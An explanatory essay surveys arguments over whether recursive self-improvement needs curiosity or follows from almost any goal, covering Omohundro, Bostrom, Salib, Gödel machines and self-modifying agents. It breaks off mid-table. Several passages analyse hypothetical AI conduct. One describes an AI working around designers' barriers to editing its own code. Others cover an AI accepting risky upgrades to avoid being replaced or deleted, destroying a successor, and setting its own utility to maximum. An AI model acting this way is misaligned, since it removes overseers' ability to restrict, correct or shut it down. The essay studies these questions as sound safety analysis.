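# Recursive self-improvement: whether it requires curiosity or follows from any goal

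## What the question asks and the terms it needs

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves itself in ways that make it better at producing further improvements. Researchers disagree about what would start this process. Some argue that a capable system with almost any goal will try to improve itself, because greater ability helps it reach the goal. Others argue that lasting self-improvement requires something like curiosity, and that a system with one narrow task will stay narrow.

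Suppose a chess program's only instruction is to play well, and it can also plan, read its own code and change that code. Would it ever set out to redesign itself? If it did, would the redesign succeed? Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, answers yes to the first question for a robot much like this program. The chess engine Stockfish plays better than the best humans and never rewrites itself, but it has no means of considering its own code, so it is little evidence about a program that does.

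### What makes self-improvement recursive

The classic argument comes from I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The dispute about curiosity begins here, because Good's premises concern only the machine's ability to design machines and don't include a reason why it would.

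Ordinary learning is a weaker process. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write one round of improvement as

X(k+1) = I(k)[X(k); Φ(k)]

Here k numbers the versions of the system, X is whatever changes, Φ is the feedback, and I is the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. A chess program that adjusts itself over a million practice games changes X a million times, but the rule for making the adjustments stays the same. The process can become recursive when the improver also changes.

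*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) sorts cases similarly, by how long a change lasts and what it affects. A program that reconsiders a move but doesn't store the lesson has made a local improvement. If it stores the lesson for later games, it has adapted persistently. If it revises how it decides which lessons to store, the paper classifies that as recursive development.

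A single upgrade is not enough for recursive self-improvement either. If the chess program rewrites its move search to run twice as fast, it plays better chess but may be no better at rewriting code. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits this distinction to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in the 2000s reserved the term for gains in a system's ability to improve, rather than gains at its task.

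Published definitions differ in strictness. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) requires only that a system help modify itself, keep the modifications, and use the revised version for later work and later improvement. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) requires a measurable gain. The successor must make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and such gains must continue across successive systems. The stricter definition is more useful here because a system could meet the looser one even if its changes made it worse at improving itself.

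Even the stricter test does not guarantee acceleration. *From Grind to Grasp* cites evidence that research effort has risen while research productivity has fallen across a range of industries. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that each improvement makes the program 10 per cent faster at finding improvements, but the next one is 25 per cent harder to find. Progress then slows even though the program keeps getting better at improving itself, because each improvement takes 1.25/1.10, or about 1.14, times as long as the last.

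The word "self" also needs defining. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it in a purely structural sense, to mean that the process feeds back into itself, which implies nothing about identity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* applies the term to an AI system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor. A successor may be a separate system with separate goals, so an agent with every reason to speed up its own search could still have reasons not to build a replacement.

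### Goals, rewards and exploration

A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, as the chess program pursues winning. An instrumental goal is one the agent pursues because it helps with something else, such as getting more computing power in order to win. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, including self-improvement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues for a weaker version, in which resources could become instrumentally valuable to a system even if acquiring them is not one of its final goals, depending on the system and its constraints.

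A reward is a signal that shapes an agent during training. It differs from a goal because the trained agent may not end up pursuing what earned the reward. A task reward is the signal for doing the assigned task well. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Chentanez, Barto and Singh, 2004) gives the example of backgammon, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A curiosity reward, which many papers call an intrinsic reward, is an added signal for novelty, surprise or learning, whether or not these help with the task. In the paper's simulated playroom, the agent earned a curiosity reward when a light or sound changed in a way it had failed to predict, and the reward shrank as its predictions improved.

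Exploration means choosing actions for the information they bring, whatever causes the choice. The chess program explores when it tries an unfamiliar opening to find out how good the opening is. A curiosity reward could cause that choice, and so could a plan to win more games.

Open-endedness belongs to a system's output and says nothing about its wants. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended when an observer finds the things it produces both novel and learnable. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting the T-th product after seeing the first t. The two conditions are then:

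- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. Something less predictable always lies further ahead.
- Learnability: for all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the history always helps with what comes next.

A television showing random static fails on novelty, because an observer soon learns the distribution of the noise and then has nothing more to learn. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, it fails on learnability, because the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Hughes and colleagues judge that AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the best human players, passes both tests, because during training it kept producing strategies that surprised human experts and that the experts could learn from. AlphaGo only played Go, so a system can be open-ended and still be narrow, meaning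 that people built or instructed it to do one kind of task.

### Three meanings of "requires curiosity"

The claim that self-improvement requires curiosity can mean any of three things.

- *The agent values learning for its own sake.* Discovery is one of its final goals, so the chess program would study an endgame that never arises in play.
- *The agent behaves exploratively, for whatever reason.* It tries strange openings, perhaps only because doing so wins games in the long run.
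- *The search around the agent preserves novelty.* People or software generate many variants of the program and keep the odd ones in an archive, a store of earlier variants, including weaker ones, from which the search can branch again. No single variant has to be curious.

In much of the argument over AI curiosity, people infer from an AI's exploratory behaviour that it values discovery. Nate Soares objects to this inference in *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. He distinguishes curiosity as something people enjoy and care about, as a drive that evolution installed, and as a set of behaviours useful for working out how the world works. He grants that an effective AI probably needs the behaviours, but it does not follow that the AI will care about discovery for its own sake.

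*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how estimating the value of information could replace curiosity. Suppose the chess program's usual opening wins 60 per cent of games. An untried opening wins either 40 or 75 per cent, with even odds, which averages 57.5. A program that compares only these averages will never play the new opening. But suppose that twenty trial games are enough to reveal which figure is right, and that a hundred games remain. The trials yield 11.5 wins on average. For the other eighty games the program uses whichever opening is better, and so wins 67.5 per cent of them on average, or 54. The total is 65.5 wins, against 60 for never experimenting. With only twenty games left, the same experiment would yield half a win fewer than the usual opening. The program can decide whether to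 explore by comparing these expected wins, without any preference for novelty.

The program may not have the numbers it needs, because nobody can list in advance the odds of a discovery nobody has imagined. According to the supplement, a capable mind could notice how often apparently idle investigation has proved useful and plan to do more of it. That seems right for a mind that is already very capable. But one commenter on Soares's post replies that although a superintelligence may be able to arrive at curious behaviour by planning, something has to get it to that level first, and a built-in drive may be an effective way to do so.

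Soares and his critics are arguing about what goes on inside one mind, so their argument doesn't apply to the archive. A search procedure can preserve unusual variants regardless of what goes on inside any of them.

### Whether it would try, and whether trying would work

The subject involves two questions, motive and success. Motive concerns whether an AI would try to improve itself, and what would lead it to try. The word does not imply feelings. Success concerns whether the attempt would produce lasting gains. Peter Salib separates the two in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026). He grants that self-improvement may be technically possible, even easy, but argues that most AIs able to do it would have good reasons not to, because an improved AI would threaten the original much as smarter-than-human AI threatens humans. An AI could also have the motive and not succeed. A chess program,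 for example, could put great effort into rewriting itself and run out of useful changes after a week.

The motive can also lie in different places. It may lie in the agent, as when the chess program works out that a better version of itself would win more games. It may lie in the outer loop, which is the procedure that decides which variants of a system to make, test and keep. An outer loop that copies the program with random changes and keeps the winners will tend to produce stronger programs, even if none of them can represent the idea of improvement. Or it may lie with developers who want a stronger product and tell an AI system to build one.

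In most published work, the motive for improvement comes from outside the agent. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all study what they call bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed external standard and people audit the results. Their classification takes the objective as given. Anthropic similarly says that when it uses AI to develop AI, people supply the goal and increasingly leave the method to the model.

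This limits what many experiments can show. If people write a loop that tells a system to improve itself and it does, they learn that it can succeed when told to, but not whether it would have started unprompted. If an agent ignores a chance to improve itself, they still don't know how well it would do if told to try.

### The competing views and what they predict

Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the convergence view, which holds that almost any final goal is enough to motivate self-improvement. The chess program can have this motive without any interest in programming or knowledge, provided it sees that a stronger player wins more games and that it could become one. It would investigate for the same reason, as a means to winning. The view is mainly about motive, and it assumes an agent that can plan, understands its own design well enough to change it, and stands to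 gain enough to make the change worthwhile.

The exploration view holds that a search that keeps only changes that raise its current score will discard those that would become useful later, and will eventually run out of changes that help immediately. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compares a closed loop of improvement to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, and argues that recursive gains need diverse inputs. Hughes and colleagues make the larger claim that superhuman AI must be open-ended, and that training on ever larger datasets is unlikely to produce open-endedness by itself. Holders of this view expect a narrow task alone to produce a narrow system, but disagree about whether novelty must come from a drive in the agent or a search around it.

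An intermediate view is that ordinary goals themselves produce curiosity. According to another reply to Soares's post, training on the task reward alone will produce exploration if the environment contains things worth finding out and the agent can remember what it learns and has time to benefit from it. If any of these conditions is missing, exploration is not useful, so it does not appear. Exploration may therefore be necessary for self-improvement without anyone having to add it.

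These views do not cover every position. Salib and the online discussion *No Basic AI Drives* both deny the motive for self-improvement, and neither appeals to curiosity. *No Basic AI Drives* argues that a machine told to reach Africa, but not how, might as well wait for continental drift to take it there. This argument is stronger against loosely stated goals than against a goal such as winning as many games as possible, where delay means fewer wins. A reply in the same discussion is that if one early system in a thousand improves itself and takes over the world, it matters little that the other 999 do not.

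The convergence and exploration views can also both be right. A chess program might have every reason to improve itself and still fail because it doesn't explore new approaches. The views conflict when one treats the task as sufficient for self-improvement and the other does not. The table shows what to expect if each view is right. An ablation, in the fourth row, is an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what that part contributed.

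| Kind of evidence | Convergence view | Exploration view | Curiosity as a product of ordinary goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments from rational choice (motive) | Greater ability serves most goals, even after costs | An agent cannot plan for improvements it has no way to foresee | The value of information justifies exploring |
| Mathematical results (motive and success) | Self-improvement or power is optimal for most goals | Search by score alone gets stuck on some problems | The best policy for an ordinary goal already includes exploration |
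| Training experiments (mainly success) | Task reward is enough for a capable learner | Agents without a curiosity reward or novelty search stall | Exploration appears where the task repays it and fades where it does not |
| Ablations of self-improving programs (success) | Keeping only the best variant works about as well | Removing the archive slows or ends progress | The archive matters less as the agent proposing changes gets better at exploring |
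| Behavioural tests of language-model agents (motive) | Agents with unrelated tasks improve themselves when it would help | Agents keep to the task unless something rewards novelty | Agents explore about as much as their task and training reward |
| Observation of systems in use (mainly motive) | Capable narrow systems widen their own abilities unasked | Narrow systems stay narrow until people extend them | Breadth follows the breadth of the goals and the training |

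## The argument that almost any goal favours self-improvement

The convergence view rests on an argument from rational choice, which Omohundro set out in 2008 and Nick Bostrom revised in 2012. It concerns what an agent would do if it always picked the action that best served its goal. The argument works for a large class of agents, but a smaller one than "almost any goal" suggests, because upgrades take time and can go wrong.

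### Omohundro's premises

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to model their own operation and improve themselves. In steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The system has a goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it.
2. Those actions include changes to its own software or hardware.
3. Some of these changes would make it better at achieving the goal from then on.
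4. The system understands itself well enough to find such changes and foresee their effects.
5. It will therefore make them, unless they cost too much or something prevents it.

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, applies the first premise to neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms. The argument depends mostly on the third premise. A better search method helps a chess program in every later game, while a good move helps it only in the current one. Omohundro describes the gain as lasting forever and mentions the resources it requires only in passing. That emphasis is reasonable if the program has an unlimited future, but misleading if it has only one match to play.

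In a 2016 post, Omohundro summed up the argument by saying that if your goal is to play good chess, and better algorithms would help, you should try to improve your algorithms. This is a claim about what the program should do, so predicting what it will do also requires the first and fourth premises, that the program acts on its reasons and can recognize this reason.

Omohundro calls the result a "drive", and defines drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He is pessimistic about counteracting this one. If people deny the system access to its own code, he expects it to treat the barrier as a problem to solve. If they give it an aversion to editing its code, it might build a second program to do the forbidden computations, or add a new layer of software and edit that. A system equally averse to these workarounds would have no reason to use them, but its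 designers would have to anticipate every one.

Improvements are valuable because they last, but this also makes mistakes more harmful. If the chess program accidentally rewrites itself to prefer draughts, it will stop playing chess. Omohundro therefore expects a self-improving system to deliberate before each change, study its own workings and write down its goals explicitly. In his account, the tendency to improve comes with a tendency to protect the goal, and the two can conflict.

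### Bostrom's version and its exceptions

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) drops the word "drive". He points out that most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. *Instrumental succession* records similar complaints about Omohundro's "want" and "try", although Omohundro never meant these words to imply a conscious mechanism.

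Bostrom argues that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue things that would help them across a wide range of goals and situations. He covers self-improvement mainly under "cognitive enhancement". Better reasoning improves an agent's decisions, which makes it more likely to achieve its goals.

Bostrom pairs this argument with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He says we cannot assume that a superintelligence would share human values such as scientific curiosity. An agent that cares only about calculating digits of pi would still have reason to become smarter. But it would have no reason to learn things that make no difference to its calculations, since in the standard formal model of decision-making, information that never changes a decision has no value. Bostrom's view therefore implies that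 an agent would learn what serves its goal, so a chess program might study compiler design but would ignore bird migration.

Bostrom also gives several reasons why an agent might decline to become smarter:

- Intelligence and knowledge may cost too much in time, effort, storage or processing. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for good and then digests part of its own brain.
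- The agent may have reliable expert advice and so need little intelligence of its own.
- One of its final goals may be to remain ignorant of certain facts.
- Other agents may trust it or deal with it more readily if it lacks some ability or information.

Bostrom disagrees outright with Omohundro on whether an agent would remove all its inconsistencies. Omohundro argues that inconsistent preferences leave an agent open to exploitation. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to remove all such flaws, including ones nobody is exploiting yet, if the repair takes little enough effort. Bostrom replies that an agent which expects to meet no clever bookmakers, or which never bets, loses little by keeping some incoherent beliefs and may save effort. This seems right, so the argument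 favours useful repairs but not perfect rationality.

Bostrom is most confident that a rational agent would value cognitive enhancement very highly in a special case, where its goals are fairly unbounded and it could become the first superintelligence, gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else. A chess program whose goal is to win a single match is far from this case.

### When an upgrade is worth making

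How much an agent gains from improving itself depends on its circumstances. Suppose an agent has 100 days to produce as many units as possible of whatever its goal calls for. It produces one unit a day, but it can spend the first ten days upgrading itself, producing nothing, and then work at double the rate. It would produce 100 units without the upgrade and 180 with it, since it would work for 90 days at two units a day.

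More generally, let T be the number of days available, t the days the upgrade takes and k the factor by which it multiplies the rate. The upgrade is worth making when

k(T − t) > T, which rearranges to T > tk/(k − 1).

With t = 10 and k = 2, the threshold is 20 days. An agent with less time than that should start its task without improving itself first. The threshold is much higher for modest improvements. If the same ten days produced only a 10 per cent speed-up, it would be 110 days, and even an agent with 100 days should not stop to improve itself.

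The choice also depends on the chance, p, that the upgrade ruins the agent, so that it produces nothing. The expected output is then (1 − p) × 180, which falls below 100 once p exceeds 80/180, or about 44 per cent. An agent that cares only about expected output should therefore accept even a 40 per cent chance of ruin. One that cares more about avoiding total failure would accept less risk.

Suppose that further doublings are available but each takes twice as much work as the last (10 days, then 20, then 40). The left half of the table gives the results if upgrades speed up only production. In the right half, each upgrade also doubles the speed at which the agent makes later upgrades, which offsets the extra work, so every doubling takes 10 days.

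| Number of upgrades | Days spent (faster production only) | Units by day 100 | Days spent (faster upgrading too) | Units by day 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 180 | 10 | 180 |
| 2 | 30 | 280 | 20 | 320 |
| 3 | 70 | 240 | 30 | 560 |
| 8 | 2,550 | 0 | 80 | 5,120 |

If only production speeds up, the best plan is to stop after two upgrades, because a third leaves just 30 days for the work itself. A longer deadline would change this, but slowly. The third upgrade becomes worthwhile only when the agent has more than 110 days, and the fourth only when it has more than 230. If upgrading speeds up as well, the agent should spend 80 days improving itself before it produces anything. (A ninth upgrade gives the same total as the eighth.)

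The goal is the same in both halves of the table, but self-improvement works better in one than in the other. An agent's motive for continuing therefore depends partly on how well it expects self-improvement to work. The argument from goals alone can justify a first upgrade, but it cannot establish whether the agent should make a second.

### Limited, short-term and mixed goals

Now suppose the agent wants only 15 units, as soon as possible. Without the upgrade it finishes on day 15. With the upgrade it spends ten days improving and seven and a half producing, and finishes halfway through day 18. It should not upgrade, however intelligent it is. The upgrade saves time only for orders of more than 20 units.

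Impatience has a similar effect. Suppose the agent has no deadline but values each day's output at a fixed fraction d of the previous day's. Ten days of delay multiply the value of everything that follows by d¹⁰, and the upgrade doubles it, so the upgrade is worth making only if 2d¹⁰ > 1, which requires d to be above about 0.933. An agent that discounts the future by more than about 7 per cent a day should therefore not make the upgrade.

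Even a small goal can give an agent reason to keep using resources and improving itself. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only aim is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if checking has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do, it has no reason to stop. The same reasoning could lead it to build better instruments or improve its own ability to count. To remove this motive, designers would have to do more than limit the number of paperclips. They could, for example, penalise the agent for effort or let it stop when it is reasonably sure.

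A few goals give an agent reason to avoid self-improvement. Omohundro calls such goals "perverse" and gives the example of wanting to turn oneself off. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds the goals of being as unintelligent as possible and of using as few resources as possible. It also describes two AIs with the same goal, where the weaker one might destroy itself to leave the stronger in control. Similar reasoning could apply in more ordinary cases, since an agent that mainly wants the work done may do better to hand it to a more capable system than to become one.

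Most practical agents also have several goals, which creates a gap in the argument. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that something can help with one of an agent's goals without helping with the whole set. The paper is about self-preservation, but the point also applies to self-improvement. A chess program might have two goals, to win and to keep running the code its owners have reviewed. Rewriting itself would serve the first goal and defeat the second, and which goal prevails depends on how much weight the program gives each.

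The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that Bostrom's reasoning also needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and that the leading accounts undermine the conclusion. For the agent that wants 15 units, upgrading promotes the goal compared with doing nothing, because the agent does finish on day 18, but sets it back compared with simply starting work. Nearly every goal favours self-improvement over doing nothing, but an agent that is choosing what to do will compare it with the best alternative, and far fewer goals favour it over that. *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, gives a formal argument for a stronger conclusion: if an agent's desires are random, the probability that it chooses to enhance its own cognition is no more than 50%.

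### Whether someone has to build the incentive in

These limits all concern agents that consider improving themselves. *No Basic AI Drives*, posted on LessWrong in 2011, suggests, more basically, that an AI might never consider it. Its author sees general intelligence as a potential that an agent uses only when something prompts it to. A child without evolved drives, such as hunger or the wish for status, would have the usual potential and do nothing with it. Researchers who worry about AI risk don't expect an AI to be friendly to humans unless someone designs it to be. The author sees no more reason to expect self-improvement without design, since it is also complex behaviour. On this view, a machine with the goal of reaching Africa might wait for continental drift to take it there, because its goal doesn't include being quick or efficient.

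Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, objects to the argument that almost any goal favours self-improvement, in particular when it is applied to AIs of the kind that already exist. The author asks how intelligent a chess program would have to be before it started improving its chess without limit. A commenter answers that it never would, unless something outside it supplied a motive. The commenter is right about conventional chess engines, which choose only among moves and cannot consider their own code.

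Several commenters replied that the post misdescribes agents that maximise something. Programmers give a chess program the aim of checkmate, and it finds the moves itself. A maximiser with a model of the world can similarly rank plans by how much of the desired result each would produce. If rewriting its own code is among those plans and ranks highest, the maximiser will do it without any separate instruction. By contrast, an agent that accepts any adequate plan might well sit and wait.

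They also disputed the idea that an AI would be indifferent to delay. One commenter imagined an AI that gains 100 points of utility by being in Africa and has a one-in-ten-million chance each year of breaking down. Leaving now is better than leaving next year by only a hundred-thousandth of a point, so even a tiny disadvantage to leaving early would outweigh it. Impatience is a better reason to act soon, and people usually want their machines to be quick. But impatience also discourages investment, because an agent that discounts future rewards heavily will set off for Africa at once rather than first redesign its engine.

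The most practical reply is that smart developers with a particular goal in mind intend to include a routine that looks for better options. One commenter conceded that an AI that waits for continental drift exists among all possible programs, but said it behaves exactly like a program that does nothing. Such programs are easy to write, and many people write them, but the commenter thought they had little bearing on what those developers write. Another commenter compared this with engineering, where we can infer little about the bridges engineers build from the fact that most possible bridges would collapse.

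This reply supports much of the post author's case, because developers who add a routine that looks for improvements have built the incentive in. By the end of the thread, the author accepted that an agent that maximises expected utility and has a detailed model of the world and itself would have the tendencies Omohundro describes, but still held that such an agent is a sophisticated design that nobody would produce by accident. Both sides could therefore accept that the argument holds for agents that meet its premises. They disagreed about how likely developers are to build such agents, which reasoning about rational choice cannot settle.

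### Whether an AI would avoid creating its successor

Salib's argument that an AI would refuse to improve itself relies on the standard reasons for fearing superhuman AI: capable systems can have almost any goal, they tend to seek resources and protect themselves, and giving them the right goals is hard. These reasons apply whether the creator is a human or a machine.

In his example, an AI that makes paperclips builds a more powerful AI to collect steel. The new AI starts taking apart the old one's hardware, and destroys the old AI when it tries to switch the new one off. Giving the new AI the same goal may not help, because if each AI counts only the paperclips it makes itself, the old one has still created a stronger competitor.

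Salib argues that an AI may not preserve its goals by copying its training objective exactly, because the objective people wrote for training may not be what the trained system pursues. A system trained to make paperclips may have come to value collecting steel, because steel and paperclips went together during training. Its successor, trained on the same objective, might come to value collecting aluminium instead. To pass on its actual goals, the first system would have to find them in its own internal workings, and researchers have not solved that problem for the systems they build.

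Salib then argues that an AI will probably notice the danger before it can improve itself. To improve itself deliberately, it must understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might act in unexpected ways. That understanding is enough to see the risk, but self-improvement also requires skill in AI research. Making a successor safe is harder still, because it must be capable and also have the right goals. He concludes that AI systems will stop improving themselves at around human level until they can control what they create. He allows one dangerous exception, a narrow system built for self-improvement that is as good at it as a chess engine is at chess, but never becomes aware of its situation. He says this would not really be *self*-improvement, because people would be directing it.

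The calculation above can include Salib's worry. If a successor with different goals produces nothing the original agent values, a changed goal is as bad as a ruined machine, and the 44 per cent limit applies. The limit falls with each upgrade. After a successful first upgrade, the agent can expect 180 units if it stops and 280 if a second upgrade works, so it should refuse the second when the risk exceeds about 36 per cent. Salib's argument therefore holds only if the risk is large or the agent is cautious, and only if the agent is safe without the upgrade. Suppose there is an even chance that people will replace the agent before it produces anything, and that the upgrade would prevent this. Not upgrading then yields only 50 units on average, so the agent should accept a risk of up to 72 per cent. Several of Salib's readers made the same point, that an AI facing deletion has little to lose.

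Their more important objection is that many upgrades don't create a new mind for the AI to worry about. An AI could move to faster processors, add memory, attach a calculator or search engine, or change its algorithms in ways it can prove harmless to its goals. It could also run temporary copies of itself and delete them when they finish a task. Each safe upgrade might make it better at checking the next. One reader added that simple goals are probably the easiest to check, in which case Salib's barrier would restrain a single-minded paperclip maker least.

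Salib accepts that some upgrades carry less risk but doubts that they would transform an AI's abilities. He adds that a backup may not help, because a version whose goals have changed will not want to restore the old one. Small errors can also accumulate. If each upgrade has a 1 per cent chance of changing the agent's goals unnoticed, the chance that they survive a hundred upgrades is only about 37 per cent. Better checking that cuts the risk per upgrade to 0.1 per cent raises that to about 90 per cent. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) supports the concern with a theoretical analysis. It finds that an agent that optimises imperfectly can drift exponentially from its original goals as it modifies itself, whereas an agent that merely lacks some knowledge does not.

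The reply about small upgrades refutes the claim that AIs would avoid self-improvement altogether, but it does not show that they could keep improving themselves indefinitely. An agent that follows Salib's reasoning would make the changes it can check and stop when it reaches changes it cannot, much like Omohundro's cautious self-modifier.

### The timing problem

Salib's argument assumes that an agent has reason to protect its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to do so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), someone is instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. Southan and colleagues argue that an agent never breaks this rule by abandoning a goal, because it has not yet failed to achieve the goal before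 giving it up, and has no duty to pursue it once the goal is no longer its own.

A critic illustrates the problem in an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and the wall will stay unfinished. According to the paper, she can leave the button unpressed without being irrational at any time. The critic objects that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, whether or not she later regrets the unpainted wall, because at that moment she still wants a blue wall and is turning down something she needs to get one.

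The critic has the stronger argument, at least for the agents Omohundro describes. They rank actions by how well those actions serve their current goal, and pressing the button ranks highest. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, reach a matching formal conclusion that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of its modifications and judges the future by its current utility function, the rule it uses to score outcomes. An agent that judged each future moment by whatever goal it had at that moment would have reason to give itself trivially easy goals, as another participant in the discussion observed.

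In the same discussion, Southan agrees that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it and is usually rational. He says the paper disputes only the claim that dropping the goal is irrational, and that he is not predicting what AIs will do. The paper therefore leaves Omohundro's claim of a tendency largely unchallenged, because a tendency requires only a reason that usually applies.

The objection also does not apply directly to self-improvement. Southan and colleagues accept that it is normally irrational for an agent to ensure that it will lack a means it needs, except when that means is the goal itself. A chess program that refuses a necessary upgrade still has the goal of winning when it plays and loses, so there is no timing problem.

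There are two indirect effects. The first is that self-improvement is an investment, and an agent that expects its goal to change has less time to benefit from it. If the agent in the example knew that it would lose its goal on day 15, it would produce ten units by then with the upgrade and 15 without it, so it should not upgrade. The second effect weakens Salib's argument, in which an AI declines to improve itself because its successor might pursue something else. If rationality does not require an agent to protect its goals, the agent may accept that risk without making a mistake, even though the risk is one of the main reasons to refuse an upgrade.

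## Mathematical results on self-modifying and power-seeking agents

Arguments from rational choice leave unclear how many goals would favour an upgrade and whether an agent would ever look for one. Several researchers have built mathematical models that make these questions more precise. The answers depend on what each model assumes, which is usually either that the agent already searches for upgrades or that it already plans perfectly.

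### A program that rewrites itself only on proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. The name refers to the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. In Schmidhuber's main example, utility is the total reward the program can expect from now until its last time step, T:

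u = E[r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T)]

The machine starts with two programs running side by side. One does the task, perhaps badly, and the other searches for proofs using axioms that describe the hardware, the starting code, the utility function and whatever the designers know about the environment.

Suppose the task is to list the legal moves in chess positions, for one point per position. The program handles one position a second and has 1,000 seconds left. A rewrite then goes roughly as follows:

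1. The proof searcher tries out small programs that generate proofs. One of them proposes new code that lists moves twice as fast and takes ten seconds to install.
2. Using the axioms, it compares switching to the new code at a particular time, t, with leaving the old code running. Switching yields 990 × 2 = 1,980 points and not switching yields 1,000.
3. It completes a proof of what Schmidhuber calls the target theorem: u(switch at t) > u(don't switch at t).
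4. A checking routine confirms that the proof ends in a statement of this form and that there is still time to switch at t.
5. At time t, the routine hands control to the new code, which may overwrite almost anything, including the proof searcher.

The target theorem is a stricter condition than it appears, because the old code would keep searching for rewrites if the machine left it running. Suppose the twofold rewrite would delete the proof searcher, but the old code would find a tenfold speed-up 20 seconds later that also takes ten seconds to install. Waiting is then worth 20 + 970 × 10 = 9,720 points. The target theorem is false, so a machine with true axioms cannot prove it and will wait. Schmidhuber's optimality result follows from this comparison. Any rewrite the machine makes is better, by the machine's own utility function, than waiting for any alternative it would have found later.

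The result holds for any utility function that designers can formalise, but which rewrites the machine makes depends on the goal. Even without a curiosity reward, the machine might change its task program to run experiments if the knowledge would bring in more reward than it loses by running them. A machine with a 100-year life might spend ten years building faster hardware. But if a machine gets the most reward by repeating one simple action forever, as quickly as possible, it may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

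This supports the convergence view about when self-improvement is useful. It doesn't show that an agent would start improving itself unprompted, because the designers build in the search for rewrites before the machine starts running.

Useful proofs are also rarely available. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms that can express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the machine must ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. Two practical obstacles are probably more important. The first is the time the search takes. Schmidhuber's initial searcher gives longer proof-generating programs a smaller share of its time. If programs are strings of instructions from a set of ten, a program 20 instructions long gets about one part in 10²⁰. Schmidhuber proves that the search is optimal up to a constant factor, but that factor can be about 10²⁰.

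Better theorem provers can reduce the computation needed to find a proof, but they cannot supply missing axioms, which are the second obstacle. To prove that a new way of judging chess positions will win more games, the machine needs assumptions about how its future opponents will play. The axioms may be probabilistic, but then the proof is only as reliable as the probabilities. People who improve real software mostly test their changes rather than prove that they will help. Schmidhuber's earlier systems modified themselves and kept a change only if they had received reward faster since making it. The later Darwin Gödel Machine also relies on tests.

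### When an agent would change its policy or its goal

A Gödel machine can rewrite its utility function if the change scores better on the current one. Everitt and colleagues studied which other agents would protect their goals in this way. In their model, each action includes both what the agent does in the world and whether it modifies itself. The agent can change its policy, which is its rule for selecting actions, or its utility function. It can make any change at any time without using any resources.

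The researchers use the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. They compare three types of agent, which differ in how they score the future. For illustration, suppose the agent values each step at 0.9 times the one before, so that a steady average utility of x per step is worth 10x in total. If it leaves its goal alone, it averages 0.6 per step. If it changes the goal, it stops trying to win and averages 0.1 per step by the original measure.

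| Type of agent | How it scores the future | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have then | 6 | 10 | Changes the goal |
| Ignorant | By its current function, assuming its behaviour stays the same | 6 | 6 | Is indifferent, and may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | By its current function, allowing for changes in its behaviour | 6 | 1 | Keeps the goal |

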